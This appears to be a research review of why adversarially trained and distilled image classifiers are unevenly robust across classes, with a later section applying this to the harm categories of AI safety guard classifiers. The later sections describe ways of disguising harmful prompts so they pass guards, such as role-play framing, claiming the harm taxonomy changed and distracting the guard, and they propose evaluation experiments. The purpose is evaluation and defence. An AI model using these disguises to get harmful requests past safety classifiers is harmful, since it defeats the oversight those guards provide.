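Adversarial training lowers overall accuracy, which might by itself widen the gaps between classes. Xu and colleagues use a mathematical model to show that it can also raise accuracy on the easier class while lowering it on the harder one. Their model has two equally common classes with bell-shaped distributions, and the harder class is more spread out. The effect appears even in one dimension.

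Suppose every item has a single score. Scores in the easier class have a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, and those in the harder class have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. The classifier assigns every item with a score above a threshold t to the harder class. An attacker can move any score by up to 1.

**Ordinary training.** The mean error is lowest where the two curves have the same height, because moving the threshold slightly would then lose as many items from one class as it gained from the other. With φ as the standard normal curve, this condition is:

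φ(t + 2) = ½ · φ((t − 2) / 2)

Taking logarithms gives 3t² + 20t + 12 − 8 ln 2 = 0, and the relevant solution is t ≈ −0.34.

The attacker pushes the easier class up by 1 and the harder class down by 1, so their means become −1 and 1. At the old threshold, the easier class has an error of P(Z > 0.66) = 25.5% and the harder class has an error of P(Z < −0.67) = 25.1%, where Z is standard normal. The average error is 25.3%, and the two classes are almost equally robust.

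**Adversarial training.** The classifier now chooses the best threshold for the shifted means:

φ(t + 1) = ½ · φ((t − 1) / 2)

This gives 3t² + 10t + 3 − 8 ln 2 = 0, so t ≈ 0.24.

| Error | Threshold −0.34 | Threshold 0.24 |
|---|---|---|
| Easier class, clean | 4.8% | 1.3% |
| Harder class, clean | 12.1% | 18.9% |
| Easier class, under attack | 25.5% | 10.8% |
| Harder class, under attack | 25.1% | 35.2% |
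| Mean, under attack | 25.3% | 23.0% |

At the old threshold, the easier class under attack is about twice as dense as the harder one, so raising the threshold slightly corrects about two easy items for every hard item it newly misclassifies. This ratio falls as the threshold rises, and above 0.24 further increases no longer reduce the mean error under attack. Adversarial training minimises that mean, so it moves the threshold to 0.24, which lowers the mean error by 2.3 points but raises the harder class's error by 10.

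In this example, the easier class improves even on clean inputs, whereas all ten CIFAR-10 classes lost clean accuracy. Xu and colleagues explain the loss in every class with a second version of the model, which adds many weak features that an attacker can overturn. Adversarial training makes the classifier ignore those features, which raises the clean error of both classes. They prove that the increase is larger for the harder class.

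In the model, a class is harder when its data are more spread out. Real classes can also be hard because they resemble one another, as cats and dogs do, so the model probably captures only part of the cause.

### Heavier weights and larger attacks for weak classes

One remedy is to give weak classes more weight. In the example, counting each item in the harder class twice moves the best threshold to −0.33, where both classes have a 25.2% error rate under attack. This lowers the harder class's error by 10 points and raises the mean error by 2.3 points.

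Weighting works less neatly in a neural network. Xu and colleagues split each class's error under attack into two parts:

error under attack = error on clean images + boundary error

Boundary error is the share of images that the classifier gets right until an attack changes its answer. Raising the weight on this error for deer, to as much as 4.5 times that of other classes, reduced boundary error for deer but increased the error on clean images of deer. Training with larger attacks on deer, up to 2.5 times the normal size, reduced boundary error without this increase.

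The one-dimensional example cannot reproduce this benefit. Doubling the attack strength on the harder class during training moves the threshold only from 0.24 to 0.18 and lowers the error under the normal attack by one percentage point. That classifier can adjust only its threshold, while a neural network can learn to rely on different features.

Xu and colleagues' method, Fair Robust Learning (FRL), starts from an adversarially trained network and repeatedly measures each class's errors on held-out images. If a class's clean error exceeds the average by more than a set margin, FRL increases the class's weight in proportion to the excess. For boundary error, it can increase the weight, the size of the training attack (up to 16/255), or both. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a margin of 5 points.

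| Training | Clean, average | Clean, worst class | Under attack, average | Under attack, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 84.5% | 66.2% | 43.6% | 17.3% |
| FRL, boundary weights | 84.0% | 77.5% | 42.4% | 26.7% |
| FRL, attack sizes | 83.1% | 75.1% | 48.1% | 24.5% |
| FRL, both | 83.0% | 73.2% | 47.3% | 30.5% |
| TRADES | 80.4% | 60.9% | 50.7% | 22.4% |

Using both raises worst-class accuracy under attack by 13.2 points and lowers average clean accuracy by 1.5 points. Average accuracy under attack also rises, but a method can achieve that without treating classes differently. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, penalises the classifier for changing its answer under attack. At the setting in the table, its average accuracy under attack is 3.4 points higher than FRL's, but its worst-class accuracy under attack is 8.1 points lower.

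*Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) distinguishes two imbalances. Attacks succeed more easily on images from some classes ("source" classes), and they push images towards some wrong classes more often than others ("target" classes). The paper's training method tries to balance both.

Weights can only shift the emphasis of training between classes, but better training data can make weak classes more robust without making others less so. Mou, Yue and colleagues, in *Fairness is essential for robustness*, made the hard training examples more varied. For one CIFAR-10 network, average robustness rose by 2.13% and worst-class robustness by 4.50%.

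### Minimising the worst class's loss

A more direct remedy replaces the average over images with a maximum over classes:

min over f of max over classes c of [ average loss under attack in class c ]

In the one-dimensional example, applying the same idea to error rates gives a threshold of −0.33, where both classes have an error rate of 25.2%. Moving the threshold in either direction would increase the error rate of one class.

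A common training method is the repeated reweighting described earlier, which gives each class a weight λ and raises it for classes with high losses:

new λ_c = λ_c · exp(γ · loss_c), rescaled so that all the weights add up to 1

The constant γ determines how fast the weights change. Suppose three classes start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0. With γ = 1, their new weights are 0.22, 0.27 and 0.50.

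*Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares several remedies on a ResNet-18. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack and average clean accuracy. For CIFAR-100, the last column averages the ten worst of the 100 classes, because each class has only 100 test images.

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 attacked, average | CIFAR-10 attacked, worst | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 attacked, average | CIFAR-100 attacked, worst ten |
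|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 84.0% | 46.4% | 16.8% | 57.2% | 21.8% | 2.3% |
| FRL | 82.3% | 46.5% | 28.1% | 55.5% | 21.1% | 2.8% |
| Balance Adversarial Training | 86.7% | 48.2% | 20.7% | 62.7% | 22.6% | 2.5% |
| Worst-class adversarial training | 81.1% | 46.0% | 29.5% | 46.0% | 17.5% | 3.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the worst-class method gains 12.7 points in the worst class and loses 3 points of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, it gains 1.5 points in the worst ten classes and loses 11.2 points of clean accuracy. A likely reason is that some of the 100 classes stay weak whatever weight they receive, so raising their weights mainly shifts training away from classes that could have improved.

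### Choosing a teacher for a worst-class objective

Wang and colleagues studied worst-class objectives in distillation. They measured accuracy on clean images, so "robust" in their title refers to the worst class and not to attacks. The student minimises the highest of the class losses, but with the teacher's probabilities in place of true labels:

max over c of (1 / π̂_c) · (1 / n) · Σ p_c(x_i) · ℓ(c, f(x_i))

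Here p_c(x_i) is the teacher's probability that image x_i belongs to class c, π̂_c is the average of those probabilities over all n images, and ℓ is the student's loss if c is the correct class. If the teacher assigns an image a 70% probability of being a cat and 30% of being a dog, the image counts partly towards both classes.

Wang and colleagues then ask how far this quantity can be from the student's true worst-class loss. In simplified form, their bound is:

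difference ≤ B · max over c of the average of | p_c(x) / π̂_c − η_c(x) / π_c | + estimation error

B is the largest possible loss, η_c(x) is the true probability of class c for image x, and π_c is the true frequency of class c. The estimation error again reflects limited data. The bound depends on whether the teacher's probabilities are correct up to a constant factor within each class, not on how often its predictions are right, so a teacher can have very low accuracy on its worst class and still teach well.

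For example, suppose a tenth of all animal photographs show foxes. One fifth of the photographs are blurry, and 40% of those show foxes, compared with 2.5% of the rest. A teacher that outputs these exact probabilities never predicts "fox", because "fox" is never the more likely label, so its accuracy on foxes is zero. A student can use only the teacher's probabilities but double the weight of foxes. It then labels every blurry animal a fox, and classifies 80% of the foxes and 87% of the other animals correctly. Overall accuracy falls from 90% to 86%, but accuracy on the worst class rises from zero to 80%.

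The experiments support the claim that a teacher's worst-class accuracy poorly predicts its student's. Wang and colleagues trained teachers and students of the same size with either the standard or the worst-class objective. The table gives the students' worst-class accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets. TinyImageNet has 200 classes.

| Teacher's objective | Student's objective | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
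|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 87.7% (94.3%) | 43.8% (74.6%) | 4.2% (59.7%) |
| Standard | Worst-class | 90.9% (92.5%) | 43.0% (68.7%) | 17.8% (47.8%) |
| Worst-class | Standard | 90.1% (94.1%) | 45.3% (73.7%) | 10.5% (56.6%) |
| Worst-class | Worst-class | 85.1% (89.6%) | 27.6% (54.8%) | 6.0% (39.5%) |

On CIFAR-10, the best student came from the standard teacher, even though that teacher's own worst-class accuracy was 86.5%, against 90.1% for the teacher trained with the worst-class objective. Using that objective for both teacher and student gave the lowest average on all three datasets. This seems to be partly because these students set their class weights using the teacher's labels on held-out images. When Wang and colleagues used true labels instead, worst-class accuracy for this combination rose to 87.3%, 42.7% and 16.2% on the three datasets.

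Training the student with the worst-class objective also lowers average accuracy more on some datasets than on others. With a standard teacher, the drop is 1.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 11.9 on TinyImageNet. Using the objective only for the teacher reduces the drop to 0.3 and 3.1 points and still improves the worst class on every dataset.

Class weights can also lose their effect when a network is large enough to fit every training image, because its loss is then close to zero whatever the weights. Wang and colleagues therefore build the weights into the margin by which the correct class's score must exceed the others. If one class has four times the weight of another, its margin must be larger by ln 4, or about 1.4, to achieve the same loss.

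### What distillation does to the disparity

*Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation from the Perspective of Robust Fairness* (Yue, Mou et al., 2023) distilled a large robust network into a ResNet-18 using four methods. ARD is the stronger method from *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, described earlier. IAD relies less on the teacher where the teacher's predictions may be unreliable. RSLAD uses the teacher's probabilities for both clean and attacked images. MTARD uses two teachers, one accurate on clean images and one robust.

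The table gives the student's accuracy under AutoAttack as a share of the teacher's, for the teacher's least and most robust classes.

| Method | Cat | Car |
|---|---|---|
| ARD | 72.5% | 93.1% |
| IAD | 79.8% | 94.7% |
| RSLAD | 89.7% | 94.6% |
| MTARD | 63.5% | 96.1% |

Every student kept a smaller share of the teacher's robustness on cats than on cars. These shares exaggerate the contrast because the teacher classified only about 23% of attacked cat images correctly. RSLAD lost about 2.4 percentage points on cats. It would have lost more on cars, 3.8 points, if the teacher classified 70% of attacked car images correctly.

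Robustness was less equal between classes in all four students than in the teacher, as measured by the normalised standard deviation (the spread between classes divided by the average). Wider and deeper students came closer to the teacher or surpassed it, which Yue and colleagues take as evidence that the capacity gap causes the inequality. But the measure also improves if a larger student is more robust overall and the spread stays the same.

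The paper's results suggest that network size matters more than distillation. The same ResNet-18, trained with TRADES and no teacher, had a worst-class accuracy of 21.2% under AutoAttack, higher than any of the four distilled students (16.1% to 20.9%). RSLAD raised average robustness from 49.0% to 51.2% but left worst-class accuracy about the same, while ARD and MTARD clearly lowered it.

### Weighting classes by how quickly attacks succeed

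Yue and colleagues propose adding class weights to distillation. They count how many PGD steps it takes to change the student's answer on each image, up to ten. This gives more detail than recording only whether the attack succeeds, since an image that fails after one step is much more vulnerable than one that lasts nine. A class's weight is:

weight = 1 / κ^β, rescaled so that the weights average 1

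Here κ is the average number of steps for the class, and β controls how strongly the weights differ. If attacks need four steps on cats and eight on cars, cats get twice the weight of cars when β is 1 and four times the weight when β is 2. The method recalculates the weights after each pass through the training data.

The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 for each method with and without these weights.

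| Method | Average, unweighted | Average, weighted | Worst class, unweighted | Worst class, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 49.1% | 49.1% | 16.9% | 29.2% |
| IAD | 49.0% | 49.3% | 18.6% | 25.6% |
| RSLAD | 51.2% | 51.2% | 20.9% | 25.1% |
| MTARD | 46.1% | 50.6% | 16.1% | 22.6% |

The weights hardly change ARD's average, but they lower accuracy on other classes. If the worst class gains at least 12.3 points and the average of ten classes stays the same, the other nine must lose about 1.3 points each on average. MTARD instead loses accuracy on clean images, where its average falls from 87.1% to 82.0%.

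The gains also depend on which checkpoint researchers keep. Worst-class robustness fluctuates a lot during training, so Zhao and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the best combination of average and worst-class robustness for every method they tested. With this selection, ordinary RSLAD had a worst-class accuracy of 25.5%, and RSLAD with Yue and colleagues' weights had 25.4%. Better checkpoint selection may therefore have given RSLAD most of the improvement that seemed to come from the weights, though other differences in training could also have contributed.

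### A different temperature for each class

Zhao and colleagues change the labels instead of the weights. A sharp soft label, which puts most of its probability on one class, pushes the student towards that class more strongly than a smooth label does. They first tested this without a teacher by comparing two networks. The first was trained on labels that all gave 20% of their probability to wrong classes. For the second, that share was 5% in labels for hard classes and 35% in labels for easy ones. The second network had higher accuracy under attack in the two hardest classes (30.2% compared with 24.2%, and 39.1% compared with 30.9%), while the average was almost the same.

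When a teacher model provides the labels, temperature controls how sharp they are, and a temperature below the usual 1 makes them sharper. At 0.5, for example, a label of 66.5% cat, 24.5% dog and 9.0% car becomes 86.7% cat, 11.7% dog and 1.6% car.

All classes start with a temperature of 1. After each pass through the data, the method updates each one:

new temperature = old temperature − 0.1 · (class loss − average loss) / largest difference from the average

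For example, if the losses are 2.0 for cats, 1.0 for dogs and 0.6 for cars, the average is 1.2 and the largest difference from it is 0.8. The new temperatures are 0.9 for cats, 1.025 for dogs and 1.075 for cars. The method keeps temperatures between 0.5 and 5 on CIFAR-10, with separate sets for clean and attacked images.

The table compares versions of this method with RSLAD, on which it builds, again under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

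| Method | Average | Worst class |
|---|---|---|
| RSLAD | 51.3% | 25.5% |
| Class-specific temperatures | 50.3% | 31.0% |
| Temperatures and class weights | 50.0% | 31.8% |
| Temperatures, weights and attack sizes | 49.2% | 35.0% |

Adjusting only the temperatures adds 5.5 points to the worst class and lowers the average by 1.0. All three adjustments together add 9.5 points and lower the average by 2.1. With another small network, MobileNet-v2, adjusting the temperatures adds 6.4 points and lowers the average by 2.0. On CIFAR-100, the average falls by 1.1 and the ten worst classes gain only 1.9 points, from 3.7% to 5.6%, so they remain almost unprotected.

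The adjustment needs to follow the student's progress. When Zhao and colleagues fixed the temperature at 0.5 for hard classes and 5 for easy ones, the average fell to 45.3% and the worst class to 24.4%, both below ordinary RSLAD. The teacher's labels also help, giving a worst-class figure of 31.0%, compared with 25.7% when the method was applied to smoothed true labels.

Sharper labels help only where the teacher is right. If the teacher assigns a 60% probability of "dog" to an image of a cat, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises that to 69%, which trains the student more strongly toward the wrong label. Zhao and colleagues' proof that lower temperatures help hard classes assumes that the teacher predicts correctly.

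The benefit extended to non-adversarial alterations. On images with random noise, accuracy on the worst class rose from 49.3% with RSLAD to 54.7%, and average accuracy rose slightly. On images with altered colours, worst-class accuracy rose less, from 53.6% to 55.4%.

### Distilling without the original images

Developers who have a robust teacher but not the images it trained on can train a generator to produce synthetic images and distil on those. In *FERD*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that students trained this way have roughly the same strong and weak classes as their teacher, but with larger gaps between them, even though the synthetic data had equal numbers of images per class. They also found that attacks succeed more often when they push an image towards particular wrong classes. For example, it was especially easy to get a plane misclassified as a truck.

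Their method, FERD, changes both how many images each class gets and what those images contain. It attacks the synthetic images and measures the margin by which the teacher still prefers the right class. It then generates a larger share of new images for classes with small or negative margins. The least robust class's share rose to 31.4%, compared with an equal share of 10% for each of the ten classes.

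To change the content, FERD identifies the features in each image that small alterations easily disrupt. It trains the generator so that these features, taken alone, do not indicate any particular class. It then creates attacks that spread the teacher's wrong answers across all classes, so that the student trains on more than the easiest confusions.

The table compares FERD with DFHL, an earlier method that also uses no original images, on CIFAR-10.

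| Student and method | Clean, average | PGD, average | PGD, worst class | AutoAttack, average | AutoAttack, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, DFHL | 74.4% | 51.2% | 36.9% | 36.4% | 18.5% |
| ResNet-18, FERD | 79.9% | 55.1% | 38.6% | 39.3% | 19.6% |
| MobileNet-V2, DFHL | 70.8% | 48.5% | 34.0% | 32.6% | 13.7% |
| MobileNet-V2, FERD | 78.0% | 52.6% | 36.7% | 38.0% | 20.1% |

FERD improves every average, so it does not simply move robustness from strong classes to weak ones. The worst-class gain of 15.1 points that the paper highlights comes from MobileNet-V2 under a weak, one-step attack. Under AutoAttack, the gain is 6.4 points for MobileNet-V2 and 1.1 for ResNet-18. With 1,000 test images per class, the 1.1-point gain could easily be due to chance.

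The choice of attack also changes how FERD compares with methods that use real images. Under PGD, its ResNet-18 student gets 38.6% accuracy on its worst class, slightly better than the 36.5% that Zhao and colleagues report for class-specific temperatures. Under AutoAttack, FERD gets 19.6% and class-specific temperatures get 31.0%. FERD's student seems to resist PGD much better than it resists attacks in general.

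Li and colleagues also tested FERD with equal numbers of images per class. Compared with that version, generating more images for weak classes lowered average clean accuracy by 0.6 points but raised clean accuracy in the worst class by 4.4. Under PGD, it raised average accuracy by 0.7 points and worst-class accuracy by 4.0.

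## Whether results on image classes apply to harm categories

Adversarial training and robustness distillation leave image classifiers far less robust on some classes of photographs than on others. The experiments behind this finding assume that every class has the same number of training images, every image belongs to exactly one class, an attacker can make only small changes, and all errors count equally. None of the four holds for safety classifiers, but some of the image results don't depend on these assumptions.

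### Equal classes and single labels

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports gaps in robustness between image classes even when each class has the same number of training images, so unequal amounts of data can't explain the gaps. Training a guard on the same number of prompts for every harm category would therefore probably not make it equally robust in all of them.

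Unequal data makes the problem worse. Suppose a change in training lets a student catch 2% more of 10,000 disguised violence prompts but 10% fewer of 1,300 disguised self-harm prompts. It catches 200 more of the first and misses 130 more of the second, so its average improves. With 10,000 prompts in each category, the same change would lower the average, but a change that gained 3% on violence and lost 2% on self-harm would still raise it. In this respect the image results do apply to guards, because training on an average objective can make a student worse on a hard category whenever it can't improve on every category at once.

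Harm categories can be scored more independently than image classes, however. An image classifier's probabilities add up to 100%, so raising "cat" lowers "dog". A guard can instead have a separate output for each category, which lets it raise its score for fraud without lowering its score for privacy. The students that Cruz Filho and colleagues built this way assigned two or three categories in 4.5% to 8.2% of their unsafe verdicts. The categories still share the rest of the network, so training a small student to do better on one may make it worse on another.

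Overlap between categories can also hide a guard's weakness in one of them. Suppose a guard detects fraud 80% of the time and privacy violations 50% of the time, and the two detections are independent. It will flag 90% of prompts that involve both. A test of the privacy category therefore needs prompts that violate privacy and nothing else.

Such prompts may be hard to find. *GMP* (2026), a moderation benchmark in which most unsafe items have several labels, argues that overlapping definitions force models into arbitrary choices and add noise to their scores. *A Systematic Review of Open Datasets* (2025) re-sorted prompts written for image generators into a common taxonomy. Many prompts originally labelled "criminal activity" ended up under "economic harm", and the rarer categories all overlapped with others. *Aegis2.0* handles overlap by grouping detailed categories into themes and counting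 any prediction within the right theme as correct. That makes scores more stable, but a high score for a theme can hide poor performance on one of its categories.

### Attacks without a size limit

Text has no equivalent of the limit on how far an attacker can change each pixel in an image. *Position* (2025), a paper on attacks against language models, notes that researchers almost always leave the attacker's search unbounded and have no common standard for which changes are valid. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), the only constraint is that the changes must be in natural language.

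The mathematical model that Xu and colleagues use to explain unequal robustness needs such a limit because it assumes that attacks on both classes are equally strong. To see why this matters, suppose a guard gives each text a single harmfulness score. Harmless texts score 0 on average, texts in an easy harm category 3 and texts in a hard one 2, all with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1.645 flags 5% of harmless texts. The table shows recall when a disguise lowers the scores of harmful texts.

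| Category | Plain | Score lowered by 1 | Score lowered by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 91% | 64% | 26% |
| Hard | 64% | 26% | 5% |

The easy category keeps its higher recall if the disguise lowers both categories' scores equally. But if it lowers the easy category's scores by 2 and the hard one's by 1, recall is 26% in both. For example, role-play might disguise violence much better than it disguises privacy violations, and the image results can't be used to predict whether it does. A developer can measure the drop in scores, but only for one guard and one disguise at a time.

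Attacks on guards also usually go in one direction, since an attacker wants harmful text to pass as safe and has little reason to make harmless text look harmful. In the image model, the attacker moves both classes, and training then shifts the threshold in favour of the easier one. If only harmful texts move, training lowers the threshold. Suppose harmless texts score 0 on average and harmful texts 3, with equal numbers of each and standard deviations of 1. The threshold with the fewest errors is 1.5. Training against a disguise that lowers harmful scores by 1 moves the threshold to 1.0. Every harm category that shares the threshold gains recall, but the false-positive rate rises from 6.7% to 15.9%.

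Researchers have tried two substitutes for a size limit. The first is to allow only certain word substitutions, as in the attacks that *Does Robustness Improve Fairness?* (2021) studies. This limit is clear but excludes most jailbreaks, such as presenting a request as fiction. The second, which *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) proposes, is to limit how many times the attacker can run the model. An evaluator could make the comparison fair by allowing 100 attempts per prompt in every harm category. The mathematical argument would still fail, because equal effort may lower scores by different amounts across categories.

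### Errors that matter and errors that don't

Confusing two classes is always an error in image classification, but a guard that mistakes fraud for a privacy violation still blocks the request. The errors that matter most are harmful texts passed as safe, and these are also the most common. In tests by Cruz Filho and colleagues, guards most often passed hate and defamation as safe, followed by illicit acts. Across the 19 guards in *Poly-Guard*, precision on social media content averaged 70.1% and recall only 47.9%, although the test had similar numbers of harmful and harmless items. The guards missed some of those harmful items because they were never trained to enforce the relevant rules.

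Nearly every successful attack on a guard leads to the label "safe", so a category is hard for a guard mainly when it resembles harmless text. A request for dangerous medical advice, for example, can look like any other health question. Confusion between similar classes probably explains part of the gap for cats and dogs in image classifiers, but it matters much less for guards. Image methods that spread successful attacks more evenly across the wrong classes are therefore of little use here.

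Harm categories also differ in seriousness. A worst-class objective would prioritize profanity at 50% recall over weapons at 80%, and few operators would want that. They could multiply each category's loss by a severity weight before taking the highest, but someone would have to choose the weights.

Some evidence suggests that harm categories behave less independently than image classes. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 configurations of chat models on harmful prompts in 18 categories and ten languages. Using statistical analysis, they found one dominant factor in whether models refused, 7.37 times as strong as the next. On a second dataset the ratio was 3.31, just above their cut-off of 3. They conclude that models refuse different harms mainly through a shared mechanism. If safety classifiers work this way too, distillation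 might weaken them in every category together rather than in just one.

But the analysis shows only that models that refuse one kind of harmful request tend to refuse others. Every model could still do 30 points worse on fraud than on violence. Many of the 61 configurations are the same model with different sampling settings, so there are fewer than 61 independent samples. The analysis also measures whether models refuse requests, which is a different task from classifying them.

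### Worst-group training on toxic comments

The closest research on text uses CivilComments, a large set of online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. Its comments are grouped by the identities they mention, not by kind of harm. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) uses the standard measure, the lowest accuracy in any of 16 groups. Eight identities, such as Muslim or female, each have a toxic and a non-toxic group, and a comment that mentions two identities belongs to two groups.

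A low score on this measure can mean false alarms instead of missed harm. In *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026), a classifier's worst group was non-toxic comments that mention Black identity. The classifier got 44.0% of them right and wrongly flagged the other 56%. Improving accuracy on that group means flagging fewer comments, whereas raising recall in a guard's worst category usually means flagging more.

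Worst-group training on CivilComments often uses Group DRO, which repeatedly raises the weight of the group with the highest loss, as worst-class training does for images. Group DRO seems fragile when labels are wrong. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) added random label errors at increasing rates, and Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 69.0% to 50.1%, while the accuracy of another method, AFR, fell only from 66.2% to 63.3%. The paper attributes AFR's stability partly to balancing toxic and non-toxic examples, since toxic comments are scarce for every identity.

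This is a warning for guard developers, because a teacher's labels also contain errors, and consistent errors may do more damage than random ones.

Worst-group training can also produce false alarms that a higher threshold won't remove. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) compared ordinary training with a worst-group method and with reweighting. The worst-group method raised the average toxicity score of harmless comments mentioning white people from 0.214 to 0.253, while reweighting lowered it to 0.129. But both methods scored between 1.5% and 4.3% of harmless comments about identities above 0.99, and ordinary training scored none that high. A platform that automatically removed only the comments its classifier was most certain about would still remove these. The problem was not visible in the usual ranking measure, which both methods improved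 by similar amounts.

### Compressed text classifiers

*Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding* (2021) found that as language models were pruned more heavily, their accuracy fell faster on hard test examples than on easy ones, which a model can solve with a shortcut.

In a broader test, Gee, Zugarini and Quadrianto (2024), in *Are Compressed Language Models Less Subgroup Robust?*, compared BERT, a language model from 2018, with 18 smaller or modified versions, training each version five times on each dataset. On MultiNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the groups depend on the right answer and on whether the second sentence contains a word such as "no" or "never". On CivilComments, the four groups are toxic and neutral comments that do or don't mention an identity. The table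 gives average and worst-group accuracy for some of the versions.

| Version | MultiNLI, average | MultiNLI, worst | CivilComments, average | CivilComments, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, 109M | 82.6% | 64.1% | 93.0% | 52.2% |
| DistilBERT, 67M | 80.1% | 58.4% | 92.9% | 50.4% |
| BERT-medium, 41M | 79.0% | 55.5% | 92.7% | 55.0% |
| BERT-mini, 11M | 72.6% | 40.5% | 92.6% | 56.5% |
| BERT-tiny, 4M | 64.9% | 19.3% | 92.0% | 54.3% |
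| BERT-base, 8-bit after training | 78.0% | 57.6% | 92.4% | 35.2% |
| BERT-base, trained for 8-bit use | 79.4% | 57.3% | 92.5% | 60.2% |

Results on MultiNLI follow the pattern seen in images. Going from BERT-base to BERT-tiny lowers performance by 18 points on average and 45 in the worst group. On CivilComments, however, 11 of the 18 versions did better than BERT-base in the worst group. Gee and colleagues suggest that BERT-base overfits this dataset and that a smaller model generalises better across groups.

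A change in how readily the models flag comments could also explain it. The worst group for BERT-base must be toxic comments, because getting 48% of either neutral group wrong would push the average far below 93%. Most of the distilled models caught more toxic comments in both groups, but their average accuracy fell, so they must have wrongly flagged more neutral comments. The version quantized after training probably flagged fewer comments of every kind, since its worst-group accuracy fell by 17 points and its average by only 0.6. Comparing the models at the same false-positive rate would show how much of either change was more than a shift in how readily they flag comments.

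On a third dataset, US Supreme Court opinions sorted by topic, three of the smallest models had a worst-group accuracy of zero. This is the most dramatic result but also the weakest, because the smallest of the dataset's 22 groups has only three opinions in the test set, and a model can score zero by getting those three wrong.

These experiments are better evidence about small models than about distilled students. The developers of the distilled versions had trained them to copy a larger model on general text, and Gee and colleagues then trained them on each dataset's true labels. The classifiers therefore didn't learn about toxicity from a teacher, and nobody attacked them once they were trained. The results also depended on the starting model. TinyBERT, which has the same number of parameters as DistilBERT, reached 72.7% accuracy in the worst MultiNLI group, well above BERT-base. When the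 researchers repeated TinyBERT's distillation, they got 54.0%, and they suspect that the public version had already been trained on MultiNLI.

### Adapting the remedies

Category weights are the easiest image remedy to transfer, and they have already helped small guards with rare categories. To set them, a developer needs the category of each training prompt. To adjust them during training, the developer also needs held-out prompts in every category. Wang and colleagues describe a compromise between average and worst-class training:

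Loss = (1 − α) · mean of the class losses + α · highest class loss

A small α limits how much performance drops on other categories. If three categories have losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 1.2, the mean is 0.6, and α = 0.25 gives a total loss of 0.75.

Weighting may achieve less than it seems to. Wang and colleagues prove that the ideal classifiers under the average, balanced and worst-class objectives differ only by a constant factor for each class. A student that already estimates probabilities well could therefore get the same result by adjusting its outputs, without retraining. Small students are not ideal classifiers, so weights may still change what they learn. Comparing weighted and unweighted students at the same false-positive rate would test this.

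Category-specific temperatures are riskier for guards than for image classifiers. Zhao and colleagues' method needs a teacher that gives a probability for each category, and it has no effect on hard labels, which are already as sharp as possible. Sharpening also reinforces the teacher's mistakes, which in a guard are mostly harmful texts labeled as safe. A developer should therefore sharpen labels only where an independent label agrees with the teacher. A temperature of 2 can also hurt easy categories, because it lowers a 90% probability to 75%, closer to the threshold.

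Adding prompts from a weak category gives the student new information, unlike adjusting weights or temperatures. But extra harmful prompts can teach a guard to flag a topic or a style. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* measured this effect by fine-tuning Llama Guard 3 8B on harmful requests with varied wording, then adding harmless counterparts.

| Training examples | Recall, new harmful requests | False positives, indirectly worded harmless prompts | False positives, XSTest |
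|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| Harmful series | 99% | 38.3% | 36.3% |
| Harmful and harmless series | 91% | 1.3% | 29.6% |
| Both, plus harmless prompts with alarming words and a distillation term | 90% | 0.8% | 13.3% |

Training on harmful examples alone nearly solved the detection problem, but the guard then flagged more than a third of harmless prompts that used indirect wording. Adding the harmless series almost eliminated those false positives but lowered recall by about eight points. False positives on XSTest, whose safe prompts contain alarming words, stayed far above the original level even with the best mixture. That mixture changed two things at once, so the table can't show how much the distillation term contributed. To limit false positives, a developer who adds 1,000 prompts about self-harm should also add harmless ones, such as questions from people worried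 about a friend.

Separate thresholds need no retraining, so they are the easiest remedy to try. The developer needs many harmless texts and a score for each category. However, false alarms add up across categories. If 12 categories each flag 1% of harmless texts independently, the guard flags 11.4% of them. Keeping the total at 1% would require a rate of about 0.08% per category, and then only about ten texts in a sample of 12,000 would exceed each threshold. In practice, the total is lower because categories often flag the same texts.

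*GLiGuard* (2026) shows a similar trade-off. This small guard model has one output that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe and others that identify harm categories. Letting the category outputs override a "safe" result raised its average F1 on five benchmarks from 87.0 to 87.7. F1 rose by 4.3 and 3.2 points on two benchmarks of clearly harmful prompts but fell by 4.0 on OpenAI Moderation. If harmful and harmless prompts in a category get the same scores, no threshold can separate them, so a developer who finds that pattern should go back to the training data.

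### An experiment that would settle the question

Researchers could test whether distillation reduces robustness more in some harm categories than in others by distilling one teacher into students of four sizes from the same model family. As a control, they would train a second set of students on human labels for the same prompts. They would train two versions of each set, one with equal numbers of prompts per category and one with the natural mixture. Three runs of each version would produce 48 students.

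The test might cover eight categories, with 500 harmful and 500 related harmless prompts in each. People who hadn't seen how any guard classified the prompts would label them. Accepting labels when three language models agree, as Mo and colleagues do, would save work, but the models could make the same mistakes as the teacher, so people should also check a sample of those labels. Prompts that violate several categories would go into a separate test.

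Researchers would then apply the same five disguises to every prompt, including the harmless ones. Otherwise a guard could do well by flagging anything that looked disguised. *Poly-Guard* offers some suitable attacks, such as claiming that the harm taxonomy has changed or distracting the guard with a reasoning task. People would have to check that each disguised prompt still contained the original request. In a second test, an automated attacker would make 100 attempts per prompt against each guard, since an attack designed for the teacher might miss a student's own weaknesses.

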